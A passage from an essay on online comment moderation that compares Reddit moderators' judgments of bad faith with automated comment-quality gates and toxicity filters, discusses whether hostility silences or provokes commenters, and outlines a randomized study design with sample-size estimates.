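Human moderators consider how people respond to correction as well as what they write. Heitmayer (2026) reports on interviews with 32 Reddit moderators who between them oversaw 123 communities. Their idea of good discussion broadly matched deliberative theory on civility and rationality, but not on equality. They thought it more important to exclude people who act in "bad faith" than to treat everyone equally. By bad faith they meant repeatedly refusing to put things right after breaking a norm. Someone who behaves better after a warning or a temporary ban has put things right and can stay.

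Goddard (2024), in *Assessing the quality of online dialogue*, a doctoral thesis that seems to draw on the same interviews, adds that moderators cared less about the breach than about the intention behind it. Warning people helped moderators judge that intention, because someone who apologises and rephrases probably meant well, unlike someone who repeats the insult.

A score for a single comment can't take this into account. *In Bad Faith* (2026) defines bad faith comment by comment, by signs such as changing the subject, dismissing evidence without engaging with it, and personal attacks. The hanging-baskets comment meets that definition because it calls people idiots. A moderator might ask the writer to remove the insult, which would keep the comment's two good reasons in the thread. A commenter who politely ignores four requests for a source could get a decent score every time, although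 the moderators in the interviews might well have banned them.

A newcomer's first mistake is often an honest one, and rejecting it automatically may discourage them from taking part. On Wikipedia, Halfaker and colleagues had the impression that most rejections of desirable newcomers came from misunderstandings about the community's norms. They suspect that tools offering only "accept" or "reject" made editors less likely to improve an imperfect contribution. An automated check that returns a contribution for revision is closer to what the moderators do, especially if it keeps the draft and shows the writer what to change.

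A moderator who judges intentions may see bad faith more readily in someone who writes in an unfamiliar dialect or holds an unpopular view, much as Wikipedia's volunteers were quick to suspect people without accounts. Software at least applies the same threshold to every comment. The interviews also record what moderators say they do, and the people they banned might describe it differently.

### When hostility silences people

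Insults can also drive people away from a site that doesn't screen comments. *Understanding Online Discussion Across Difference* (2024) reports on interviews with people who discuss guns on Reddit, twelve of whom described strong moderation as essential for talking across political lines. One said they used to post more on Facebook, where the trolls were more aggressive and personal. If moderation brings such people back, a site may gain more good comments than it loses.

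Hostility can also prompt people to comment. Actu Alt Plus' *189 participants sur 520 n'ont rien écrit* (2026) reports on a four-week Reddit experiment in which 189 of 520 participants (36%) wrote nothing, while perceived hostility pushed others to write. A hostile thread can therefore attract many comments from people who enjoy a fight. Sites that judge an automated gate by the number of comments may mistake the loss of a few quarrelsome regulars for a chilling effect, or fail to notice that quieter people have started to post.

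Surveys of a forum's users can also miss people who have left. In *Thread With Caution*'s small survey of ChangeMyView users, only 8 of 47 considered incivility a big problem, and 32 said that moderators usually removed uncivil comments. Good moderation may explain this, but anyone who had left because of incivility was unlikely to take the survey.

Concern about hostility supports a toxicity filter better than it supports a quality gate. A gate that rejects civil comments, such as a thank-you note, for lacking good reasoning can discourage their writers without protecting other people from abuse, unless its definition of quality includes civility. A site worried about hostility could filter for that alone and leave badly argued comments up.

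### What a decisive study would measure

To measure comments that people don't write, researchers need to know what those people would have said. They could ask a random sample of readers to write down privately what they think about the article before they reach the comment box. Raters who don't know which version of the site each person saw would then judge whether these private comments were acceptable. Among people whose private comments were acceptable, the share who go on to post gives p₀ on the version without a gate and p₁ on the version with one. Writing something privately may encourage people to post, but it should do so on both versions.

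Comparing what people tell the researchers privately with what they post publicly would also detect caution. The parent, for example, might mention the cold flat to the researchers but not to other readers. If such omissions are more common with the gate, it has probably changed what people are willing to say publicly.

The researchers should assign whole forums to different versions at random, because a gate also affects people who only read other people's comments. Some forums would have no gate, some a toxicity filter and some a quality gate. Others would announce a quality score but never act on it. If people post less in those forums than in forums with no gate, they do so because they dislike being judged. Any further drop under the quality gate comes from what the gate does to comments. A version that explains rejections and lets people revise could test whether the moderators are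 right about second chances.

Such a study would have to be large. If 30% of people with something acceptable to say normally post it, detecting a fall to 25% would take about 1,250 such people in each group. If only 3% normally post, detecting a fall to 2.5% would take about 17,000 in each group. Assigning whole forums to groups, instead of individuals, raises both numbers because people in the same forum influence each other.

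The site could also record when people start, change and abandon a draft, as Reddit did, but the researchers should ask permission before reading any unsent text, because people who discover that a newspaper has been reading their unposted comments would have a new reason not to take part. The researchers should report results separately for newcomers, dialect speakers and people who distrust AI, since a small average effect could hide a large one in any of these groups. The study should run for several months, because someone who keeps commenting after one rejection may leave after the third.
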